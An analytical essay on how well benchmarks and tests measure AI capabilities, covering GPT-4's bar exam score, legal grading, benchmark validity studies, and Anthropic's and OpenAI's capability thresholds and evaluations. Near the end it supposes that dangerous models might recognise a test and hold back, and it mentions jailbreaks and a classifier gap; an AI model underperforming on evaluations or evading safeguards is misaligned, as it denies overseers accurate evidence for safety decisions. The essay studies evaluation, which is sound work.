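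GPT-4's bar exam essay score is also doubtful. Official graders use a detailed scoring guide, train for the job and first mark a set of 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays reported no scoring guide and no training as bar examiners. They compared the essays with Maryland sample answers whose own scores are unknown.

None of this casts doubt on GPT-4's pass. Martínez replicated its score of 158 on the multiple-choice half, so it needed only 112 on the written half to reach a passing total of 270. Roughly 96% of first-time candidates score higher than 112 on the written half. States care about whether candidates pass, and most don't report percentiles. The part of OpenAI's claim that failed was its ranking of GPT-4 against people, which relied on an exam built to separate passes from fails.

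GPT-4's score also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Martínez gave it the multiple-choice questions with a minimal instruction, it answered 70.9% correctly, compared with 79.5% when the prompt included detailed instructions and worked examples. Among candidates who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on this half of the exam. Human candidates all get the same instructions, so their percentiles don't depend on a choice of prompt.

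### What a pass means for a person and for a model

In most US states, a new lawyer needs a law degree and a satisfactory character review as well as a pass in the bar exam. The exam doesn't test whether candidates can interview a client or meet a court's deadlines, because legal education and the first years of supervised practice are supposed to teach those skills. When a model passes the exam, nobody has checked any of the rest, so treating the pass as evidence that it can do a lawyer's job ignores most of the conditions for a licence.

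An exam score can still be evidence of a human candidate's other skills, because people learn to analyse an unfamiliar contract dispute through years of reading cases and writing arguments, which teach them much else as well. A model learns to answer exam questions differently, so researchers have to test whether its score predicts anything else.

Human candidates who do well on one half of the exam generally do well on the other, and the exam's administrators scale both halves to about the same average and spread. GPT-4 did not seem to fit this pattern, as its written score was 18 points below its multiple-choice score, a gap of about one standard deviation. Problems with the essay grading make this evidence only suggestive.

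Models also take the exam under different conditions. Martínez points out that humans sit the bar exam without books, while GPT-4 had absorbed so much text in training that it was in effect taking an open-book exam. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who object that professional exams "overemphasize precisely the thing that language models are good at". They also found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published before September 2021 but none of those published later. This suggests that it had memorised answers, though nobody has shown that it did so for the bar exam.

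Even a new exam with secret questions could mislead, because examiners choose questions with human weaknesses in mind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators and uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A student who solves its problems can presumably manage larger numbers with a calculator, but language models at the time did worse when the numbers were larger.

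A failing score is easier to interpret than a passing one. A lawyer needs to know legal rules and spot the issues in a set of facts, so GPT-3.5's very low score was a good reason not to rely on it for legal work. GPT-4's score removed that particular objection.

### How experts disagree about legal answers

Multiple-choice questions have an answer key, but most legal work is writing, and experts disagree about how good a piece of legal writing is. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, where 1 would mean no random disagreement. The reliability of the average of all 17 was 0.96. A standard formula connects the two figures:

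reliability of 17 graders = (17 × 0.58) / (1 + 16 × 0.58) ≈ 0.96

Under the usual assumptions, a model judge that always gave the essay's true grade would have a correlation of only √0.58 ≈ 0.76 with one professor's grades, but √0.96 ≈ 0.98 with the panel's average. A developer who checked it against one professor could therefore conclude that an excellent judge was mediocre. Nagl found that studies of automatic legal grading use different references and rarely report how well the human graders agree.

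According to Nagl, writing a rubric for the specific question improves agreement between a model judge and human graders more than anything else does. But such a rubric can omit part of the standard. German law requires examiners to give credit for a defensible solution that departs from the expected one, and forbids them to count one mistake twice. Suppose a student wrongly decides that a contract exists and then correctly works out the damages for breaking it. Under a rubric with the items "finds no contract" and "awards no damages", the student loses marks for both, whereas a German examiner may deduct marks only for the first. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader on alternative solutions or such follow-on errors, although examination law is most demanding on these points.

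### Rubrics against side-by-side comparison

Lawyers can also judge legal writing by reading two drafts and choosing the better one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with rubric scoring on 30 tasks from a private test set owned by the legal software company Harvey. The model's tasks included revising a contract clause, preparing questions for jurors, and answering the arguments in a brief for summary judgment, which asks a court to decide a case without a trial.

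The researchers needed answers whose order of quality they already knew. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write each answer at three levels, instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, such as precision and depth of analysis. They then recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with Harvey's rubric or compared such answers in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

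| | Rubric | Side-by-side comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer came out ahead | 54.2% of pairs | 66.9% of pairs |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

Guessing would put the better answer ahead in 50% of pairs, so both methods beat chance, though the rubrics barely do. The rank correlation is much higher for comparisons because it pools many lawyers' judgments, about 17 for each pair of levels in each task. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time.

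The rubrics did poorly partly because most of their criteria did not distinguish between the answers. About three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion score comparisons were ties. Where the scores differed, the better answer usually got more points, so the rubrics usually agreed with the comparisons on those criteria. The pattern was similar when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 replaced the lawyers.

Length complicates the result. The answer that was meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. The researchers therefore had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again, after Claude had rewritten the weaker answer to make it longer than the excellent one. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time, and now they preferred it only 43.7% of the time. Suppose that length helps an answer as much as it hurts its rival, and that nothing else changed. If Q is the effect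 of quality and L the effect of length, in percentage points:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

Then L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. With length balanced, lawyers would choose the excellent answer about 57% of the time, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of pairs and nobody reversed the lengths for rubric scoring. Yang and colleagues caution that a longer legal answer may really be better because it covers more exceptions, and that rewriting the weaker answer may have improved it. The lawyers were clearly not just choosing the longer text, or they would have been "right" almost every time in the original test.

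The intended order is itself a proxy, since an answer counted as excellent if Claude had been told to make it excellent. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences were realistic, but GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 pairs, which is fairly weak confirmation. Other rubrics might also have done better than Harvey's.

Lawyers' comparisons therefore look like a cheap and reasonably good way to rank drafts, if the results are adjusted for length. They are less useful for identifying what is wrong with a draft or deciding whether it is good enough, since the better of two bad briefs still wins its comparison. Nagl accepts the JudgmentBench result but would keep rubrics as the default for exams, because a student can check and challenge each criterion. Using comparisons to rank drafts and rubrics to mark exams is sensible, provided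 that somebody first checks the rubric against the full standard.

### Testing tools on ordinary work

Tests of legal software have the same problem with naming as the bar exam. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues) describes a press release in which the company Paxton AI announced an accuracy of more than 94% on the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". Paxton's tool classifies how later cases treat earlier ones, which is difficult when a court criticises a decision without rejecting it. The data set Paxton used tested only whether a tool could tell if one case explicitly overruled another. Simple programs that count words get almost all of those questions right. A reader who knew Stanford's reputation but not the data set would have been far too impressed by the score.

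Results can also vary widely when the questions are harder. An academic study that Guha and colleagues cite found that a Thomson Reuters research tool, which the company had promoted as avoiding invented law, hallucinated on 33% of the test questions. Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests had found an error rate of 10%. Both figures could be accurate if the tests used different questions, but the company did not publish enough detail to check. A law firm would want to know which questions were closer to its own work.

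Roig's test covers more routine office work, such as finding figures in spreadsheets and querying customer databases. It has 19 types of task, each with 30 randomly varied versions so that models cannot rely on memorised answers. Most models attempted the whole set eight times. Roig reports that standard benchmark rankings predicted the results poorly. Newer Llama and Qwen models generally had higher benchmark scores than older ones but did not always do better on Roig's test.

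This is a useful warning about choosing a model from a leaderboard, but it does not settle how exam scores and professional work compare today. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which is promoting the test as an industry standard. The results date from October 2025, and nearly all the models tested were freely downloadable, not the strongest commercial systems of the time. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. They can also pass law exams, so a pass now does little to help a firm choose between them. A trial on the firm's own documents would be more informative.

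### How many benchmarks justify what they measure

Striking examples like the bar exam and the Paxton case are easy to find. Bean and colleagues looked at benchmarks more systematically. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing for benchmarks of language models. An AI model and then people screened the results, leaving 445 papers, which 29 experts reviewed.

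Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that researchers disagree about the concept or have no clear definition of it. "Harmlessness" is a typical example. Adding these to the papers with no definition gives

21.8% + (78.2% × 47.8%) ≈ 59%

A definition can be contested without being bad. Anyone who measures harmlessness has to choose one, and stating it lets readers disagree, so the missing definitions are harder to excuse than the contested ones.

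The reviewers found that 46.6% of the papers gave no evidence that the benchmark measured the concept it was meant to measure. The standard for evidence was lenient, and a paper could meet it by arguing that its design captured what users wanted. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Omitting them is a serious flaw even when a benchmark perfectly defines what it measures, because chance alone can produce a gap in a small sample. If one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 76, the four-point lead is smaller than one standard error of the difference. At these scores, a benchmark would need about 820 questions for the lead to be significant at the 5% level, or somewhat fewer if researchers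 compared the two models question by question.

The review shows that readers often have no grounds for trusting a benchmark. That is a problem, but Branford and Kraft go too far when they conclude from the review that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". A benchmark may be good even if its paper offers no such evidence, just as an untested thermometer may be accurate.

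The percentages are also less exact than they look. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a version of kappa).

### Whether tests of the same thing agree

Bean and colleagues studied what papers report. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, instead ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the results. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank the models in a similar order, and their rankings should be more alike than those of a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. The researchers dropped eight benchmarks whose scores were bunched together or unreliable, and analysed the remaining 48.

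Benchmarks of the same ability produced similar rankings, but the rankings from reasoning benchmarks were often as similar to those from knowledge benchmarks as to one another. A company that reports high scores on both kinds may therefore be reporting two measurements of much the same thing.

Safety benchmarks agreed much less. Among tests of bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. A model can look unbiased on one test and biased on another. In some analyses, the way a benchmark scored answers predicted its ranking of models better than its subject did. Benchmarks that used a model judge tended to agree with each other even when they were meant to measure different things.

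BBQ, a widely used test of bias, may partly measure reasoning ability. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may be bad at noticing what a passage leaves out. BBQ accuracy scores were more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a commercial model.

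Desai and colleagues note that weak correlation does not prove a benchmark is badly made, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that have little to do with each other. They compare this with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, which don't have to rise and fall together for the total to be useful. Two researchers may also have defined "bias" in different but equally reasonable ways. In either case, the label on a single score is still too broad, just as "Apgar score" would be too broad a name for a measure of heart rate alone.

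Strong correlation can make two benchmarks seem more alike than they are. More capable models tend to do better at almost everything, so the scores may agree because both benchmarks reflect general ability. Desai and colleagues did not control for this when comparing concepts.

Neither study sampled tests named after expert standards. Bean and colleagues covered conference papers, which excludes many benchmarks from companies and from specialist fields such as law and medicine, as well as companies' internal tests for dangerous capabilities. Their 46.6% is so only an indirect guide to how often tests named after expert standards lack support. Tests based on a licensing exam or a written guideline could do better than average because professionals have already worked out a definition, or worse because a developer who borrows a respected name may feel less need to justify the test.

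### The defence that rankings survive

A benchmark can rank systems correctly even if it measures the intended concept badly. On the bar exam, GPT-4's percentile fell from about 90 to 45 as the comparison group changed, but GPT-3.5 was close to the bottom in every group. Anyone using the exam only to decide which model was better at legal questions would have been right whichever group they chose.

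A benchmark can still rank systems correctly when its errors affect them all about equally. If two models deserve 70 and 60, and both score 15 points too high, the better one still wins. If only the weaker model gets the extra 15 points, because its developer trained it on similar questions or chose a more helpful prompt, it wins by 75 to 70. Guha and colleagues describe a real case in which Google used an unusual prompting method on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, and announced that its Gemini model had beaten GPT-4. When other people tested both models in the same way, GPT-4 came out ahead.

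The best evidence for a ranking of models would be a second ranking by experts who had judged the same models' actual work. The two rankings should agree across many models, including models of similar ability, since almost any test can separate a very strong model from a very weak one. The order should also stay the same when the prompt or answer format changes. Desai and colleagues provide part of this evidence for tests of ability. They found that different benchmarks ranked models in similar orders, but they compared benchmarks only with other benchmarks.

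Researchers can learn more from a model's answers to individual questions than from its total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes two uses for these answers. The first is to check whether a question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If strong models get a question wrong more often than weak ones, its answer key may contain a mistake. The second is to check whether the questions measure similar enough things for a single total to be meaningful. The paper's archive has more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models, so these checks are practical, but many developers still publish only totals.

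Benchmark rankings also become less useful over time. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning the best models' scores were too close together to separate them reliably. Such a benchmark may still rank older or smaller models correctly, but a buyer choosing between the top two would learn almost nothing from it.

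Most expert standards set a level that a person or product has to reach, and even a reliable ranking does not show whether a model reaches it. The bar exam has a passing mark, and a doctor has to decide whether a particular piece of advice is safe. A law firm can learn from a ranking which of two models drafts better contracts, but a lawyer still has to read each contract before a client signs it.

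## Company documents: capability definitions and the tests that stand in for them

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out how the company will handle the dangers of increasingly capable models. Each framework centres on capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. These thresholds are described in words, whereas the EU's legal threshold for the most powerful models is an amount of computing power. The company then has to decide which tests can show that a model has reached a capability threshold.

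### From a threshold to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Every three to six months, Anthropic's staff write a risk report that compares test results and other evidence about its models with the thresholds. The chief executive and a designated safety officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans should go ahead.

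Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot say in detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In Kaplow's terms, the thresholds are standards rather than rules, because the company fills in much of their content when it judges a particular model. This lets Anthropic adopt better tests as they appear, but it also means that the same company writes the definition, chooses the tests and announces the result, whereas an employer accused of disparate impact must answer to a court.

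Anthropic now commits to less when one of its models crosses a capability threshold. It used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its reason is that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections might set the pace of development.

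### Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

The lower threshold concerns weapons that already exist. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

The higher threshold concerns new weapons. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The team must be able to take a weapon from design to use, and the potential harm must be at least comparable to that of Covid-19.

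Anthropic has changed its definition of the higher threshold over time. In late 2025, the definition partly concerned raising a second-tier state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one, according to dave-engineer.pages.dev (2025). Two verdicts of "not crossed" from different years may therefore refer to different standards.

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how the model did in testing. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that its more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

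Developers use several kinds of evidence for such verdicts, the simplest being a knowledge test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) notes that leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But these benchmarks consist of factual questions and short computer tasks, so they do not show whether a person could do the work by hand or whether a beginner would know what to ask.

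In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. They can recognise a subtly wrong answer and ask follow-up questions, which a fixed test cannot do. They also ask better questions than beginners, so their success may overstate the danger from beginners. Anthropic's policy mentions red-teaming mainly as a way to find jailbreaks, tricks that get past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak shows that users can reach whatever information the model can provide, but not how much that information would help them.

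A trial with people comes closest to measuring whether a model can "significantly help", because researchers can compare people who have the model with people who do not. Such trials are slow and expensive, and they use harmless substitutes for the real task.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory and received no protocols. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured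 the models' capabilities and not their safeguards.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. Even if AI had doubled the rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than half the time.

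Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in that group completed the step. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but this result also fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

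The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but it is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The models often gave participants incorrect technical details, a weakness that later models may not share, and people have since had more practice using AI. The participants also worked alone, while the lower threshold covers groups, which could divide up the work and might keep trying for longer than eight weeks. Because the participants were novices, the trial has almost no bearing on the higher threshold, which covers well-funded teams with advanced training.

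### Expert teams and Claude Mythos 5.2

For the higher threshold, Anthropic asked teams that included specialists to produce reports with Mythos 5.2's help, then had graders score the reports. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Both appear to be harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the main results from the system card.

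| Higher threshold | Anthropic's exercise |
|---|---|
| A well-funded team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Teams with 16 hours to complete a task |
| The model replaces a world-leading specialist | Estimates of how the work would have gone without the model |
| The team can take the project from design to use | A report, graded partly on feasibility |
| Harm comparable to Covid-19 or worse | Not tested |

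No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the other scenario, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5.

The participants' answers fit the verdict of "not crossed", even though they sound alarming. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work about 7.5 times as fast. That is a large saving, but the threshold is about expertise that a team could not otherwise get. If people could have produced the same report in three weeks without the model, the model saved them time but did not replace a rare specialist. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 often misjudged how new an idea was and which technical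 details mattered, and a team would hire a specialist partly for that judgment.

However, the low feasibility scores may understate what a team with millions of dollars could achieve. The teams had significant problems with the software and tools around the model, which Anthropic says were not necessarily due to the model's own abilities. A team with that much money could probably fix such problems.

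Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's verdict but asks what higher number would have counted as crossing the threshold. The policy contains no such number, so a reader can see that Mythos 5.2 did better than Opus 5.5 but not how close it came to the threshold.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

The other main case is AI that does AI research. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, that it had met the goal by its own measurements. It defines such a system as one that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

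Much of the evidence in the September announcement is about how heavily OpenAI's researchers use AI. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, and across the research organisation, AI agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human labour. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) fairly objects that this evidence mostly measures spending, and that OpenAI wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded itself.

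OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once, which is consistent with "under human direction". There is less support for "a few days", because the longest tasks for which OpenAI's text gives a figure are these four-to-eight-hour ones, which would take at most one working day.

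In November OpenAI published results for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Its agents completed 46% of them unaided in October, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The rate varied widely by type of work: agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

These results do not refute the September claim. The tests are stricter than the definition because they exclude human help, but more lenient because their tasks are much shorter. The claim is hard to refute with any result, because "can carry out" sets no success rate. The name "intern" makes the claim sound more definite than it is. Many readers will picture someone who is about equally reliable across junior tasks, which doesn't fit a range from 25% to 79%.

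A rough calculation shows how much the claim depends on human direction. Suppose a three-day project consists of eight three-hour tasks, all of them necessary, and an agent has a 46% chance of completing each one unaided. If the results are independent, its chance of completing the whole project unaided is

0.46⁸ ≈ 0.002

or about 1 in 500. Real projects are more forgiving, because an agent can notice a mistake and go back. But a researcher who steps in at each failure could get the same agent through the whole project, and the definition would count that as a success.

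OpenAI acknowledges many of these limits. It calls its measurements preliminary and says the amount of code its teams write is easy to count but hard to interpret. It also expects overall research progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because people will spend more time on whatever the agents do worst.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is far more demanding than OpenAI's definition of an intern. A model would meet it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

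"Twice" here means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if normal progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubled progress multiplies it by 9², or 81. Some readers of an earlier version thought the threshold might refer to doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic reworded it.

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed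 that the risk of catastrophe was low but said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR then studied the company more closely and estimated that capabilities were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Applied to Anthropic's example of ninefold growth, the uncertainty is enormous:

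- at 1.3 times the normal rate, a year's progress is 9^1.3, or about 17-fold
- at 1.97 times, it is about 76-fold
- at 2 times, it is 81-fold
- at 3 times, it is 729-fold

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small compared with this range. "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately described the central estimate, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

The main published measure also covers only part of the definition. It is an internal index based on benchmark scores, so it mostly reflects well-specified tasks, while the threshold refers to AI capabilities in general. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on METR's reputation, which is better than relying on Anthropic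 alone but still doesn't let them check the reasoning.

On 9 November Anthropic said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it said in a filing for its planned share sale that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research.

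This is a reasonable reading, but it means the system card covers a narrower question than the policy does. The policy's wording about the rate of progress does not require any single model to cross a threshold. A few days earlier, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had compared the policy with METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz also rejected the system card's verdict. By the following day, that verdict alone would have given a reader the wrong impression of Anthropic's position.

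Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue its published goals on security and monitoring, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, and to get an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions, but it does not oblige the company to stop. Anthropic has promised to delay development if necessary only where it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced the broader step of pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

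### Staff surveys and judgment

Anthropic relied more on judgment as its models outgrew the tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated by that month. The problem had already appeared in February with Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model made a program run 427 times as fast, well above the 300-fold improvement that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work. According to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic based its verdict mainly on a survey of 16 staff and on their general impressions.

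Staff who use a model every day know things that no benchmark can measure, such as whether it notices when an experiment is pointless. But 16 people is a small sample, and employees have an interest in the result. They may also be poor judges of how much AI helps them. Between the second and eighth weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, the people with AI came to think it was less useful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

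A survey can also measure the wrong quantity. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI now makes them about 12 times as productive, but the threshold concerns the speed of progress. Cotra explains why the two differ so much. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power, so doubling the overall rate might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model in which the two matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that number:

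2² = 4 to 3² = 9 times

Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find. That is surprisingly close to the staff's figure of 12. The result depends on the assumptions, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. Still, it shows that if researchers in a survey said AI had doubled their output, that would be evidence against a doubling of progress.

Outside evaluators have also relied on what companies tell them. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and scores that Anthropic supplied on 212 benchmarks. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. METR (2026) took a similar approach with Mythos 5.2 and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was not certain. METR wrote both summaries, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR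 discloses all this, but a headline saying that an independent evaluator had tested the model would suggest considerably more than METR did.

### When an easy test is cautious

Developers have a good defence of crude tests that are much easier than the real task. A model that fails one is almost certainly not dangerous. A model that passes may not be dangerous either, but the company applies safeguards anyway because it cannot rule the danger out.

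Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, and that an easy test gives high scores to 99% of the dangerous models and 50% of the safe ones. The chance that a model with a low score is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.002

or about 1 in 450. Only 18% of the models with high scores are dangerous, so most of the safeguards turn out to be unnecessary. A company could sensibly accept that cost when the alternative is a catastrophe.

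Now suppose only 70% of dangerous models get high scores, perhaps because the testers used poor tools or because some models recognised the test and held back. The chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous rises to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.45), or about 6%, which is not much lower than the 10% before the test. The defence therefore works only if nearly every dangerous model would get a high score.

Anthropic acted in line with the defence in 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without being certain that the model had reached the threshold for them, according to gentic.news. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that this was early, and a cautious test should err in that direction. Anthropic later gave Claude Mythos 5 protections for both weapons thresholds even though it judged that the model had crossed only the lower one, so a mistake in that judgment would matter less.

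In August 2026, OpenAI similarly restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI gave to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of it to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. If the alarm was false, OpenAI lost less research than it would have without this shift, but the restriction also did little to slow the company's research as a whole.

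Caution also requires safeguards that work, because a test can trigger the right safeguard on time and still leave people unprotected if that safeguard has a gap. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers for chemical and biological requests had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months.

### When the defence reverses

Once models improve enough that every new one passes an easy test, the test can no longer rule out danger. A company that followed the cautious argument consistently would then treat the threshold as crossed. For the higher weapons threshold and for automated research, Anthropic has instead turned to harder tests and to judgment. A low score on a hard test is much less reassuring than a low score on an easy one. A model that fails a quiz on basic biology is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but a team whose report scores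 3 out of 10 after 16 hours might do far better with a year to work.

Thresholds that describe a finished catastrophe make this worse, according to gentic.news, because any missing element becomes a reason to say "not crossed". In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, for example, teams worked much faster with the model, and most participants said they could not have finished without it, but poor judgment and low feasibility were enough to keep it below the threshold. That verdict was probably right, though the same reasoning could produce "not crossed" for every model until one met every element at once.

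Companies can also present weak evidence of danger as strong evidence of safety. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. This was a criticism of the argument, not a finding that the risk was high. METR (2026) later said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

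A comparison with an earlier model can have the same effect. Anthropic's case in the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) starts from the observation that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic also looked directly for new problems in Opus 5, as it should have, since a model can be weaker overall but better at one dangerous task. Without that direct search, any error in the judgment of Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

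Whether lenient wording is cautious also depends on what the company wants to announce. If OpenAI had used its definition of a research intern as a danger threshold, the lenient wording would have been cautious, because it would have triggered safeguards early. But OpenAI used the definition as a goal, so the lenient wording made it easier to announce success.

### Sudden jumps

Mowshowitz doubts that exercises like the one for Mythos 5.2 would catch a sudden jump in advance. Each model does slightly better than the last, and each time Anthropic concludes that the improvement is too small to matter. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that have kept the scores low.

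Repeating the exercise before each release gives some protection, since a large jump between two models should show up in the scores. It protects much less against a jump after release. Better tools, or a second model that checks the first one's judgment, could make a team's plans more feasible without any change to the model Anthropic tested. The exercise can't cover techniques that don't exist yet, so the verdict should include a date and a description of the tools the teams had.

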